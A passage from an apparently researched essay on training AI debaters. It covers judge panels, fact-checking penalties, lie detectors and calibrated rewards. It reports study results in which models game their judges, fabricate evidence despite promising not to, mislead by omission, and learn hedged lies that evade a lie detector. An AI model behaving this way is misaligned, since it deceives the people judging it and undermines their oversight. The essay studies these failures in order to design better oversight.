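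In training, unlike in a one-off experiment, weighting by confidence would reward a debater for making the judges who agree with it as confident as possible, whether or not they had reason to be.

Panels of models did worse. Carro and colleagues gave each model judge a true or false general belief about the topic before the debate. Weighted voting among three copies of the same model raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%, a gain that was not significant, and seven copies brought no clear improvement. Discussion often made minority judges give in to the majority. In panels of three identical models, 26% of minority judges with a true general belief abandoned the right answer, while only 18% of those with a false belief adopted it.

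This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised members' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixture of judges may therefore matter more than their number, although the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

Adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

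effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time as a panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

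Using models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth about twice as many independent votes as model panels. But Kohli treats people as interchangeable in that estimate, and judges with the same politics may well make the same mistakes on a contested proposition.

Repeated votes from a single model add even less information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between such votes. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from one model judge in their mathematics experiments. If the errors in those votes had a correlation of 0.7, the eight votes would be worth about 1.4 independent votes.

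Choosing a better judge may help more than adding votes. Yang and colleagues found that their weakest judge changed its verdict 32% of the time when they swapped the order of two answers, compared with 12% to 15% for a group of stronger models. The stronger models were also much less likely to prefer an answer because it contained meaningless padding.

### The case for diverse juries

A judge's random mistakes mostly add noise to the reward, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones. According to *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, both AISI's outline of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when their members'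 errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can make the problem worse when members share a bias.

Suppose each judge has a blind spot for 10% of lines of argument, and a debater tries 50 different lines during training. At least one will almost certainly fool a single judge. If three judges have unrelated blind spots, the chance that at least one of the 50 fools a majority is 76%. With nine judges, it is 4%. But if all nine have the same blind spots, the jury is as easy to fool as one judge. And if a shared bias leaves each of nine judges only 40% likely to be right on a question, the majority is right just 27% of the time.

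This protection depends on majority voting, and a belief-shift reward that averages the panel's ratings loses some of it. If a trick moves one of nine judges by 90 points and doesn't affect the rest, the debater still earns 10 points. *RoPoLL* shows that a single faulty model judge can badly distort a simple average, while a more robust way of combining scores can tolerate faults in up to half the panel. Developers could use the median shift, which would be zero in this example, but they would then also ignore a minority of judges who changed their minds for good reasons.

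### How fast debaters exploit a judge

Debaters adapt throughout training, while human judges might take a course once or twice a year. How much this matters depends on what determines how quickly debaters learn to exploit judges. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If so, training judges would help only while they kept up with the debaters. If the judge's own ability matters more than this gap, any improvement in the judges would have lasting value.

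Wang (2026) compared the two explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using approval from one of eight fixed model judges as the reward. The judges approved more and more answers, but accuracy hardly improved and often fell. In one pairing, approval rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy dropped from 33% to 25%.

Wang also recorded how many training steps it took before a judge accepted half of the kind of wrong answers it would originally have rejected. One judge with 3 billion parameters reached this point after about 26 steps. A larger judge, with 7 billion, took about 90 steps, even though it had less of an advantage over the model it was judging. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were also fooled less by the end.

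These results suggest that the judge's ability matters more than the gap between judge and model, but Wang could not formally separate the two with only 12 pairings of model and judge. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged. Debate is meant for cases where the debaters know more than the judge, and the gap could still matter there.

Each training step used 64 answers, so the weaker judge in that comparison was half fooled after about 1,700 judgments. Twenty people each judging eight debates a day would produce that many in under eleven days. People may be harder to exploit than a small model, and these experiments had no opponent to object. Still, a training course every six months would leave debaters a lot of time to find weaknesses that the course did not cover.

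Most of the training would also use a reward model, so teaching human judges about a new trick would affect the debaters only after developers had collected new ratings and trained the reward model on them.

It's hard to predict which judges will keep rejecting wrong answers as debaters train against them. Wang's judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters came to accept between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they had originally rejected, depending on the judge. An attempt to predict this from tests made before training was inconclusive. Developers might have to train debaters against each candidate judge on questions with known answers and see which judge stays accurate longest. For human judges, they could keep some people out of training and compare their ratings with those of the regular judges. If debaters become more persuasive to the regular judges but not to the held-out ones, they have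 probably learned the regular judges' particular weaknesses. This comparison would not reveal weaknesses that everyone shares.

### Adjudicators who set their own views aside

Competitive debating has trained judges for decades. At many university tournaments, judges learn to assess a debate as a reasonable, well-informed voter with no fixed view of the motion would, so they can award the debate to a side they think is wrong. They usually start alongside experienced judges, and they have to explain their decisions to the teams.

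*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used rules of this kind for debates between models. The judges had to ignore style and rhetoric, treat unanswered arguments as conceded, and discount replies that came too late. Even with these detailed rules, a jury of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The rule about unanswered arguments stops judges from filling gaps with their own knowledge, but it is also the reason spreading works in policy debate.

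Adopting the standards of competitive debating would mean giving up the belief-shift reward. Suppose an adjudicator thinks there is a 5% chance that eating meat is wrong, and the debater arguing that it is wrong is clearly better than their opponent. The adjudicator's credence might rise to 8%, which earns the debater 3 points, but under competitive standards that debater has won.

Developers could instead ask the adjudicator how far the debate would move an undecided listener. That listener always starts at 50, so subtracting the starting point lowers every score by the same amount, and the reward is still a verdict, but on a finer scale.

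Scoring a debate by how it would affect an imaginary listener makes judges with firm opinions usable and prevents anyone from raising a score by misreporting an initial belief. But the reward then depends on the judge's idea of that listener, and a skilful debater can earn it by arguing well for something false.

Debaters also adapt to judges. In *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, a debater who won the world's largest tournament and chaired its final as a judge the next year says that competitive debating reveals more about the method's failures than its potential. One of the debater's examples is that competitors pick up buzzwords that appeal to judges' biases.

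Judges can also reward honesty through the norms they adopt. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* developed a strong norm of ruling against debaters whose lies an opponent had exposed, though they were somewhat lenient because honest debaters also made mistakes. The norm depends on judges knowing who lied, so a dishonest debater could turn it against an honest opponent by convincing the judge that the opponent had lied.

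## Penalties for inaccurate claims

Judges will miss some false claims however well developers train them, and a belief-shift reward pays for the ones they miss. Developers could therefore add a fact-checker, probably another AI model, that reads each debate and takes off points for violations such as invented evidence. A debater would then earn:

reward = belief shift − w × (number of violations detected)

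Here w is the penalty for one violation, in points of belief shift.

### When a false claim still pays

Suppose that a false claim adds d points to the belief shift, compared with the best honest use of the same words. The checker catches the claim with probability p, but reports only after the judge's final rating, so the debater keeps the d points either way. The false claim pays whenever:

d > p × w

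For example, suppose an inaccurate claim adds 6 points and the penalty is 30. If the checker catches 10% of such claims, the expected penalty is 3 points, so the debater gains 3 points on average by making the claim. At 20% the debater breaks even, and at 30% the expected penalty is 9 points, so the debater loses 3 on average.

How large the penalty d needs to be depends on how much true evidence the debater has. Even a small penalty might be enough on topics with plenty of true evidence, such as those in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, but a debater with few good facts would need a larger one.

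Developers won't know d in advance, so they might set a very high penalty to be safe. This would also penalise some true claims, because checkers flag them by mistake. In the same conversations, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims and the penalty is 30 points, the debater loses an average of 0.6 points per true claim, twice what it gains. The debater would score higher by leaving the claim out, so training would favour arguments that contain nothing to check.

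### Penalties in the Old Bailey trials

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies on their simulated prosecutors, using the stubborn juror. The first was guidance, a prompt that defined all 42 persuasion strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. In two further versions, the model also learned from clean demonstrations before reinforcement learning, 614 transcripts in which an AI auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The transcripts came from either the untrained model or GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

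Both methods improved the models' behaviour at first, but most of the improvement disappeared once training rewarded belief shift. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini kept some of their advantage after 100 steps. In one game, a model with the guidance wrote in its reasoning that it would make "No false claims or misrepresentation". It then told the juror about a nonexistent letter, gave the letter a date, and said the letter had been checked against the original estate records.

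The researchers then trained for 200 steps with a reward penalty of 0.3, equivalent to 30 points of belief shift, for each type of misaligned strategy the auditor found in a game.

| Remedy | When measured | Misaligned strategies, smaller model | Misaligned strategies, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before training | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own demonstrations | Before training | −19.2% | −27.2% |
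| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Before training | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | After training | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After training | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. With the ordinary prompt and no penalty, the belief shift they produced grew by about 76% and 132% during training. With guidance and the penalty, it grew by only 27.3% and 26.0%. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations raised these figures to 31.0% and 48.5%. Developers should want to lose any of that growth that came from fabrication, but Wei and colleagues also think the penalized models explored too few of the honest strategies that work.

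The auditor recorded only whether each type of strategy appeared, so a second fabrication in the same game added no further penalty. If each invented item adds 6 points, one fabrication lowers the model's score by 24 points after the 30-point penalty, but six raise it by 6. If every attempt at a case contains at least one fabrication, all the attempts receive the same penalty, which cancels out when the training algorithm compares them.

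The penalty reduced coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than distortive ones, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence. This may be partly because the penalty applies once per type of strategy, however often the model uses it, although Wei and colleagues did not test this. A model that cuts its fabrications from six to one still receives the full penalty. Another possible reason is that a model can easily avoid phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", but may not detect all of its own fabrications.

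Recognizing fabrications and avoiding them seem to be separate skills. Training the models to recognize fabrications barely changed their behaviour in the trials. The penalty improved their behaviour without making them clearly better at spotting fabrications.

### Truthful but misleading

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to be truthful. In their third experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to persuade people but also to "always use accurate and truthful arguments." When it argued for a theory, 5.9% of its claims were false, compared with 22.8% in the previous experiment, where the same model was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by an average of 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When the model argued against a theory, belief still fell by 11.0 points, not significantly less than before.

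Part of the fall came from the approximately 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue its assigned side, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model argued for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. A debater that has to defend its assigned side would therefore lose about a third of its effect rather than two-thirds.

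Paltering probably explains much of what remained. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points, slightly more than the experiment's average.

The experiment also tested only an instruction, without training the model to persuade while it followed that instruction. The guidance in the Old Bailey trials shows how quickly training can override a prompt.

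Penalties for false statements also don't cover paltering. Wei and colleagues published a transcript of a penalized prosecutor arguing the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, in which the unpenalized prosecutor had cited surveillance video. The penalized prosecutor invented no evidence, but its first two arguments left out testimony from one defendant's wife, who said she had put the bag on her own bed. The juror's belief in guilt still rose from 10% to 82%. None of the 11 forbidden strategies covers leaving out evidence.

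Developers could instead penalize the false beliefs that a debater leaves the judge with. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured such beliefs in simulated conversations. In one scenario, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows which of five features, such as a garage and a basement, the house has. The researchers compared the buyer's beliefs about these features with the truth, before and after the conversation. The measure rises if the buyer's beliefs become less accurate, even if every sentence the seller wrote was true.

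Across four kinds of conversation, this measure correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the speaker was, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. When Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reduce the measure, it scored 0.11, which was 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version. The trained seller also earned a lower task reward, 0.40 instead of 0.53. A larger Llama model that the researchers only told to be truthful scored 0.75.

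The method needs known facts, so developers cannot use it to check whether a judge has been misled about a contested proposition itself. They could still use it to check what the judge believes about related facts that people agree on. In the high-street example, they could ask the judge whether the town gained or lost shops. If the judge wrongly answers that it lost shops, developers could penalize the debater who mentioned the 12 closures but not the 20 openings. They would have to keep the questions secret and vary them, or debaters would learn to mislead judges only about facts the questions don't cover.

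### Ways around the checker

A checker is a second judge, so debaters can learn its weaknesses as they learn the first judge's. For example, the ratings of Hackenburg and colleagues' AI checker had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is close enough to compare averages across thousands of conversations, but it leaves about 30% of the variation in the professionals' ratings unexplained. A debater could exploit any consistent error in that remainder.

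In the Old Bailey trials, the same AI model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the improvement. A prosecutor that had learned to hide violations from this model would also have seemed to improve. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the auditor's verdicts on the six most common strategies, which offers some reassurance, but they were assessing the auditor's answers instead of reaching their own.

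The auditor's instructions also left room for insinuation. Wei and colleagues found that a model was unreliable when asked only to look for fabrications, so they counted only specific inventions, such as a named person, a document or a date. The auditor had to excuse statements that something was missing, descriptions such as "suspicious", and any conclusion drawn from real evidence, "however unjustified". These exemptions protect ordinary argument from false alarms, but they also let a prosecutor say without penalty that nothing explains how the bag got into the room.

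Fact-checks leave out much of what a persuader writes. The conversations in the first three conspiracy experiments contained about 35 claims each, but only about 12 were specific, checkable and relevant to the theory. If a penalty applies only to claims like those 12, a debater has a reason to make its case with claims that won't be checked.

Training a model to be factual can also lead it to add irrelevant claims or refuse to answer. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one model with five published methods and found that none clearly beat the original on a common benchmark. One method rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, relevant or not, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained irrelevant claims. Another gave a point for declining to answer and took one away for a wrong answer. With some settings, the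 model learned to refuse almost everything.

How developers calculate the penalty partly determines whether debaters pad their arguments or say less. If the penalty depends on the share of claims that are false, a debater with two false claims out of ten can halve that share by adding ten obvious truths. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) notes that trivially true claims inflate factuality scores in this way. If the penalty depends on the number of false claims, padding does not reduce it, but making fewer checkable claims does.

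Rewarding relevance as well as accuracy can produce better answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training for factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance kept almost all of the gain in precision and raised the win rate to 54.4%. Increasing the reward for detail lowered the win rate to 45.7%, and the answers made 88% more claims than the original model's. A belief-shift reward may have the same effect, because judges tend to change their beliefs more when they see more claims.

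### Training against a lie detector

A checker could also use a lie detector that looks for patterns in the debating model's internal activity that distinguish deceptive answers from truthful ones. This could catch a deceptive claim even when no outside source can settle whether the claim is true.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. They built 65,000 examples in which a model could answer a question truthfully or contradict information it had just been given. In one, a company's finance chief asks an AI app whether anything unusual has happened, and the information given to the app shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. A truthful answer earned 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points, and a detected lie −1.

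If the detector catches lies with a fixed probability p, a lie earns 2 − 3p points on average, which is more than the 1 point for the truth only when p is below one in three. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore have been enough to discourage lying, but after reinforcement learning with such a detector, 93% of the model's answers were lies. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% were. Lying rose suddenly, to above 85%, once the detection rate fell below about 75%.

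The simple calculation fails because p changes during training. Cundy and Gleave measured detection rates on lies already in their data, but the model could try many new lies and repeat those that escaped detection. When they let the model drift far from its original behaviour, it settled on opening its lies with the cautious phrase "Initial reports suggest". The break-even rule for debaters has the same weakness, because developers can measure p before training but need its value afterwards.

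Cundy and Gleave found two ways to limit the problem besides a better detector: keeping the trained model close to an honest original, and training it on a fixed set of answers instead of its own attempts. The second method held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. But a debater that learns only from a fixed set of debates would have less chance to discover better honest arguments.

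It might be possible to predict before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a test for this and a training schedule to prevent it. The experiments used small models on a synthetic task, programming, and school mathematics, so it is unclear whether the test would work for open-ended debate.

A lie detector would miss honest mistakes, and Cundy and Gleave's was trained only on direct contradictions, not on true statements meant to mislead. In debate, developers also assign the sides, so a detector might penalize a model for defending a view it does not hold, even when each of its statements is true.

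### What can be checked in a philosophical debate

A debate on whether eating meat is wrong may depend on claims that fact-checkers can't settle, but they can check some parts of it.

Quotations are the easiest claims to check because a checker can compare them with the original text. But an accurate quotation can still mislead. Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk but whether they can suffer. A debater could quote this to argue against eating meat without mentioning that Bentham defends eating animals in the same footnote. A checker should read the surrounding passage as well as the quoted words.

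Attributions take more judgment to check. It is easy to confirm that Bentham was a utilitarian, but scholars disagree about what many philosophers meant. A checker could penalize a debater for attributing a view to someone who explicitly rejected it, and leave disputed interpretations for the opponent to challenge.

A checker can also test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose a debater argues, "Causing needless suffering is wrong. Factory farms cause needless suffering. So eating meat is wrong." The conclusion does not follow, because the premises don't cover meat from other sources or whether buying a product makes someone responsible for how it was produced. The debater can repair the argument by adding premises on both points. This shows the judge what the argument depends on, but the checker cannot determine whether the new premises are true.

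It makes sense to penalize a debater who refuses to state a missing premise when asked, or who uses a word in two senses. For example, a debater might argue that eating meat is natural because humans evolved to do it, and then treat "natural" as if it meant "good". Penalizing every gap in an argument would be a mistake, since people often leave out obvious premises.

It is harder to check whether a debater has stated the opposing view fairly. The opponent knows its own position best, but if it earns points when the checker finds a misstatement, it has a reason to reject every summary. Developers could instead ask people who hold the view and are not judging the debate whether they would accept the summary. This would be slow, but developers could train a model on their answers to do the same job.

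The checker should not penalize claims just because it disagrees with them. For example, an AI checker might mark "Fish do not feel pain" as false, although some scientists defend that view. If it penalized one side this way more often, that side's debaters would receive less reward for reasons unrelated to their honesty, and the checker's bias would influence what both sides learned to say. Developers could test for this bias by giving the checker arguments of similar accuracy from each side and comparing how often it flags them.

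### Penalties triggered by a challenge

A debater could choose which of the opponent's claims the checker examines by challenging them. The checker would rule on each challenged claim, and the debater it ruled against would receive a penalty.

Relying on the opponent to challenge false claims could greatly reduce the amount of checking needed. Suppose a debate contains 74 claims and the checker has time to examine seven of them properly. If the checker picks them at random, a false claim has just under a 10% chance of being examined. Even if the checker never makes a mistake, the penalty must be more than 60 points to deter a false claim that adds 6. If the opponent successfully challenges half of all false claims, a penalty just above 12 points is enough.

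Challenges also need a price, or debaters will challenge everything. Suppose that a successful challenge earns the opponent w points and a failed one costs c. If the opponent thinks that a claim is false with probability r, it should challenge when:

r > c ÷ (w + c)

If debaters lose 30 points for a false claim and 10 for a failed challenge, a debater has reason to challenge any claim it thinks is at least 25% likely to be false. A larger penalty for failed challenges would reduce frivolous ones, but would also discourage an honest debater that suspects a claim is false.

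Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied a related game between language models. A sender describes something it knows about, such as a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and a receiver can pay for a limited number of checks. The sender loses points if a fully reliable check contradicts one of its statements. As statements became easier or harder to check, senders shifted between fabricating, exaggerating things the receiver could not verify, and leaving facts out. A challenge system would probably cause similar shifts in debate, though a debate opponent, unlike the receiver, may already know the facts that the other side leaves out.

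Models that did well as senders in these games often did worse as receivers, so a persuasive debater may be poor at choosing what to challenge. In self-play, the same model both makes and challenges claims. If it invents a study by mistake, the opposing copy may make the same mistake and leave the citation unchallenged. Developers could catch some of these errors by having the checker examine a few unchallenged claims at random, and by sometimes pairing the debater with an opponent from a different model family.

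## Rewarding calibrated uncertainty

A debater can avoid every penalty for inaccuracy and still leave the judge much more confident than the evidence justifies, and a belief-shift reward increases with that excess confidence. Developers could instead reward debaters for leaving the judge with a credence that fits the strength of the evidence.

### Scoring the judge's credence

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A judge who gives a true proposition a credence of 0.7 scores 0.3², or 0.09.

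The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting their true credence. If a proposition has probability p of being true and the judge reports q, then:

expected score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p. A debater's reward could be the improvement in the judge's score during the debate:

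reward = (m0 − outcome)² − (mT − outcome)²

Suppose the judge starts at 0.5 and the evidence warrants 0.7, meaning that 70% of propositions with evidence like this are true. The debater arguing for the proposition can present the evidence fairly and leave the judge at 0.7, or exaggerate it and leave the judge at 0.95.

| Judge's final credence | Belief-shift reward | Brier reward if true | Brier reward if false | Expected Brier reward |
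|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.16 | −0.24 | +0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | +0.25 | −0.65 | −0.02 |

A debater rewarded for shifting beliefs earns more than twice as much by exaggerating as by arguing fairly. Under the Brier reward, it would earn more by saying nothing than by exaggerating.

However, exaggeration still gets more reward on the 70% of propositions that turn out to be true. Fair argument gets more on average only because exaggeration is penalised so heavily on the other 30%. When training compares several attempts at the same debate, all the attempts share one outcome, so rescaling each group of rewards to the same spread would make exaggeration's frequent small gains count as much as its rare large losses. Training would then favour exaggeration again, so developers would have to turn the rescaling off.

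If both debaters receive the Brier reward for the total improvement, they share a goal, and the one assigned the weaker side may do best by conceding. Developers could keep them opposed by rewarding each turn separately. Suppose one debater moves the judge's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 and the other brings it back to 0.7. If 0.7 is the correct probability, the first loses about 0.02 on average and the second gains about 0.06. The two rewards add up to 0.04, the same as for moving the judge straight to 0.7, so a model playing both sides gains nothing by exaggerating and then correcting itself.

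### Training models to convey uncertainty

Researchers have already trained models with scores of this kind, though without an opposing debater. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to write paragraphs that help readers make good forecasts. They first had the model write many paragraphs on the same topic. A larger model then summarised these paragraphs, stating its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared, and the small model learned to imitate the summaries.

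They then used reinforcement learning on trivia questions with known answers. The model wrote a paragraph about each question's topic, and a simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer, which is also a proper scoring rule.

People's forecasts were better calibrated, and no less accurate, when they read these paragraphs than when they read paragraphs from a model trained only for factual accuracy. With simulated readers, the improvement also appeared on science and biomedical questions. Of existing methods, this is the closest to rewarding debaters based on the judge's final credence. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which debate judges cannot easily do, so the same paragraph might leave a sceptical judge with a credence of 0.4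 and a sympathetic one with 0.9.

Later projects mostly reward a model for stating how confident it is in its own answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gave a small Qwen model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model was almost as accurate as one trained the ordinary way, with rewards only for correct answers (62.1% against 63.0%). Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On mathematics problems, it was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

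The scoring rule matters when developers combine it with a reward for correctness. With the Brier score, an answer that has probability p of being correct earns p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly, so better answers always earn more. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The model would therefore learn to give up on hard questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar problem in practice, with badly designed rewards making models less accurate than training for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions.

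Scoring rules also work for questions about the future. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained forecasting models with several rules and tested them on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a better Brier score and a lower calibration error than the original model.

### Practice on questions with answers

All of these rewards depend on knowing what turned out to be true, and nobody can establish that for a contested proposition. Developers could train debaters on questions with known answers and hope that the habit of conveying uncertainty carries over to contested ones.

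Some evidence supports this hope. When Damani and colleagues tested their model on six kinds of question it had not trained on, its calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 after ordinary training. The habit carried over, but their model's error was still seven times as large as on the kind of question used in training.

These tests also used questions with known answers. Band and colleagues tested their model on biographies but removed subjective claims before scoring because no one could check them. Nobody can directly measure whether calibration carries over to contested propositions, because measuring calibration requires known answers, which those propositions lack.

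Developers could get closer by using disputes that have since been settled, such as whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers. For that dispute, they would limit both debaters to the evidence available in the early 1980s and score the judge against what scientists later established. But modern models' training data includes the outcomes of these disputes, so the debaters might steer the judge towards the right answer without learning to weigh evidence. The method would also be hard to apply to moral disputes, which are rarely settled in this way.

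If this practice were combined with a belief-shift reward on contested propositions, a debater could learn to argue carefully when a question seems to have an answer and to exaggerate when it does not.

### The judge's later view

Another substitute for the outcome is the judge's view after longer reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) similarly defines human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". A judge could report a credence at the end of the debate, spend a month reading and talking to other people, and then report again. The later credence, L, would replace the outcome in the Brier reward.

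But the debater also influences L. Suppose a fair argument moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.7, and the judge is still at 0.7 a month later. The debater earns 0.04. If an exaggerated argument instead moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.95, and reflection brings them back only to 0.9, the debater earns about 0.16. The debater gets the larger reward for leaving the judge further from the credence the evidence warrants.

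In general, if the debate moves the judge by s and a share k of that shift survives until the second report, then:

reward = (2k − 1) × s²

When more than half of the shift persists, the reward rises with the square of the shift, so it favours large shifts more strongly than the belief-shift reward does. When less than half persists, every shift loses points, and the debater does best by not changing the judge's belief. Neither result depends on whether the evidence justified the shift. The method could work only if the effects of misleading arguments faded much faster than those of sound ones.

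*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) examines a related problem, in which a forecast can change the event it predicts. In its example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper shows that the forecast with the best expected score then generally differs from what the forecaster believes. In simulations with a quadratic score equivalent to the Brier score, optimal forecasts were often off by more than 5% to 10%.

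An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is best when p is close to 0 or 1. A forecaster that can influence the outcome therefore gains by making it more certain. A debater scored against a judge's later view has the same incentive to make that view extreme.

Oesterheld and colleagues, and Chan (2022) in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, construct scoring rules that limit this problem for yes-or-no questions. However, their models assume that forecasters influence events through the probability they announce. A debater influences the later judgement through everything it argues, so these rules would not solve the problem for debate.

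### What remains after a delay

Most of a one-sided persuader's effect had faded when two studies surveyed participants again. In their 2025 study of political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In their later comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, they surveyed 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

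In both studies, less than half of the shift lasted. If debate judges forgot at the same rate, scoring debaters against the judge's later view would teach them to avoid changing the judge's mind. Judges of two-sided debates might forget faster or slower, since they would also have heard the objections.

Developers could reward only the shift that remains after the delay. This would remove some short-lived effects, such as a judge's wish to please the researchers, but it would also make the reward much noisier. If shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference immediately after a debate takes about 1,570 judges per reply. If 40% of the difference remains after a month, detecting it takes about 9,800. After ten months, with about 15% remaining, it takes around 70,000, even if judges' opinions don't drift for other reasons.

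A lasting change of belief is also not evidence that the new belief is true. People can believe a false statistic for years if they didn't notice it was false when they read it, especially if nobody they know has reason to correct it.

The comparison with human experts also gives reason to doubt that measuring attitudes after a delay would filter out persuasion by volume. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections, and that attitudes formed with less thought tend to fade faster. But 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. A more direct test would give some judges a fair case and others a deliberately selective one for the same proposition, then compare how much of each group's attitude change remained a month later.

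### A better-informed panel

Developers could avoid some of this influence by comparing the judge's final credence with the average credence of a panel of specialists. The panel would study the proposition for several days without seeing the debate, so the debaters could not persuade it. The debaters would receive more reward the closer the judge's credence was to the panel's average.

This works best when specialists know something the judge doesn't. A panel of economists could estimate better than most judges how many people would emigrate to avoid a wealth tax. But on a contested proposition, informed people disagree by definition. If five members of a ten-person panel think it 90% likely that a wealth tax is fair and the other five think it 10% likely, the average is 50%, which nobody on the panel believes. Replacing two members could move the target by 16 points.

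Scoring debaters against a panel that has not seen the debate would also penalize new arguments. Suppose the panel gives a claim a 30% probability, and a debater finds a sound objection to the usual reasoning that would move the panel to 60%. The debater would lose points if a judge heard the objection and moved to 60%. Showing the panel the debate would solve this, but the debater could then mislead the panel too. Larger panels reduce the effect of individual errors, as weighted voting did in the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, but they do not settle which experts should count.

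### Comparing judges' answers

Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method for rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the right one. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose that 40% of a large group say that eating meat is wrong, but everyone predicted that only 30% would. Those who answered yes earn ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30), about +0.29, and those who answered no earn ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70), about −0.15. The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong will usually expect more agreement than other people do, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicted.

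*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses this score as a training reward to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. The paper notes that the method can fail to reward honesty in groups of three, and that a respondent who predicts nobody will give a certain answer can lose unlimited points.

In debate, the truth serum could discourage judges from misreporting their opinions to influence the reward, but it would not correct opinions that a debater had distorted. For example, if every judge believes a survey that a debater invented, they will all honestly report the wrong credence.

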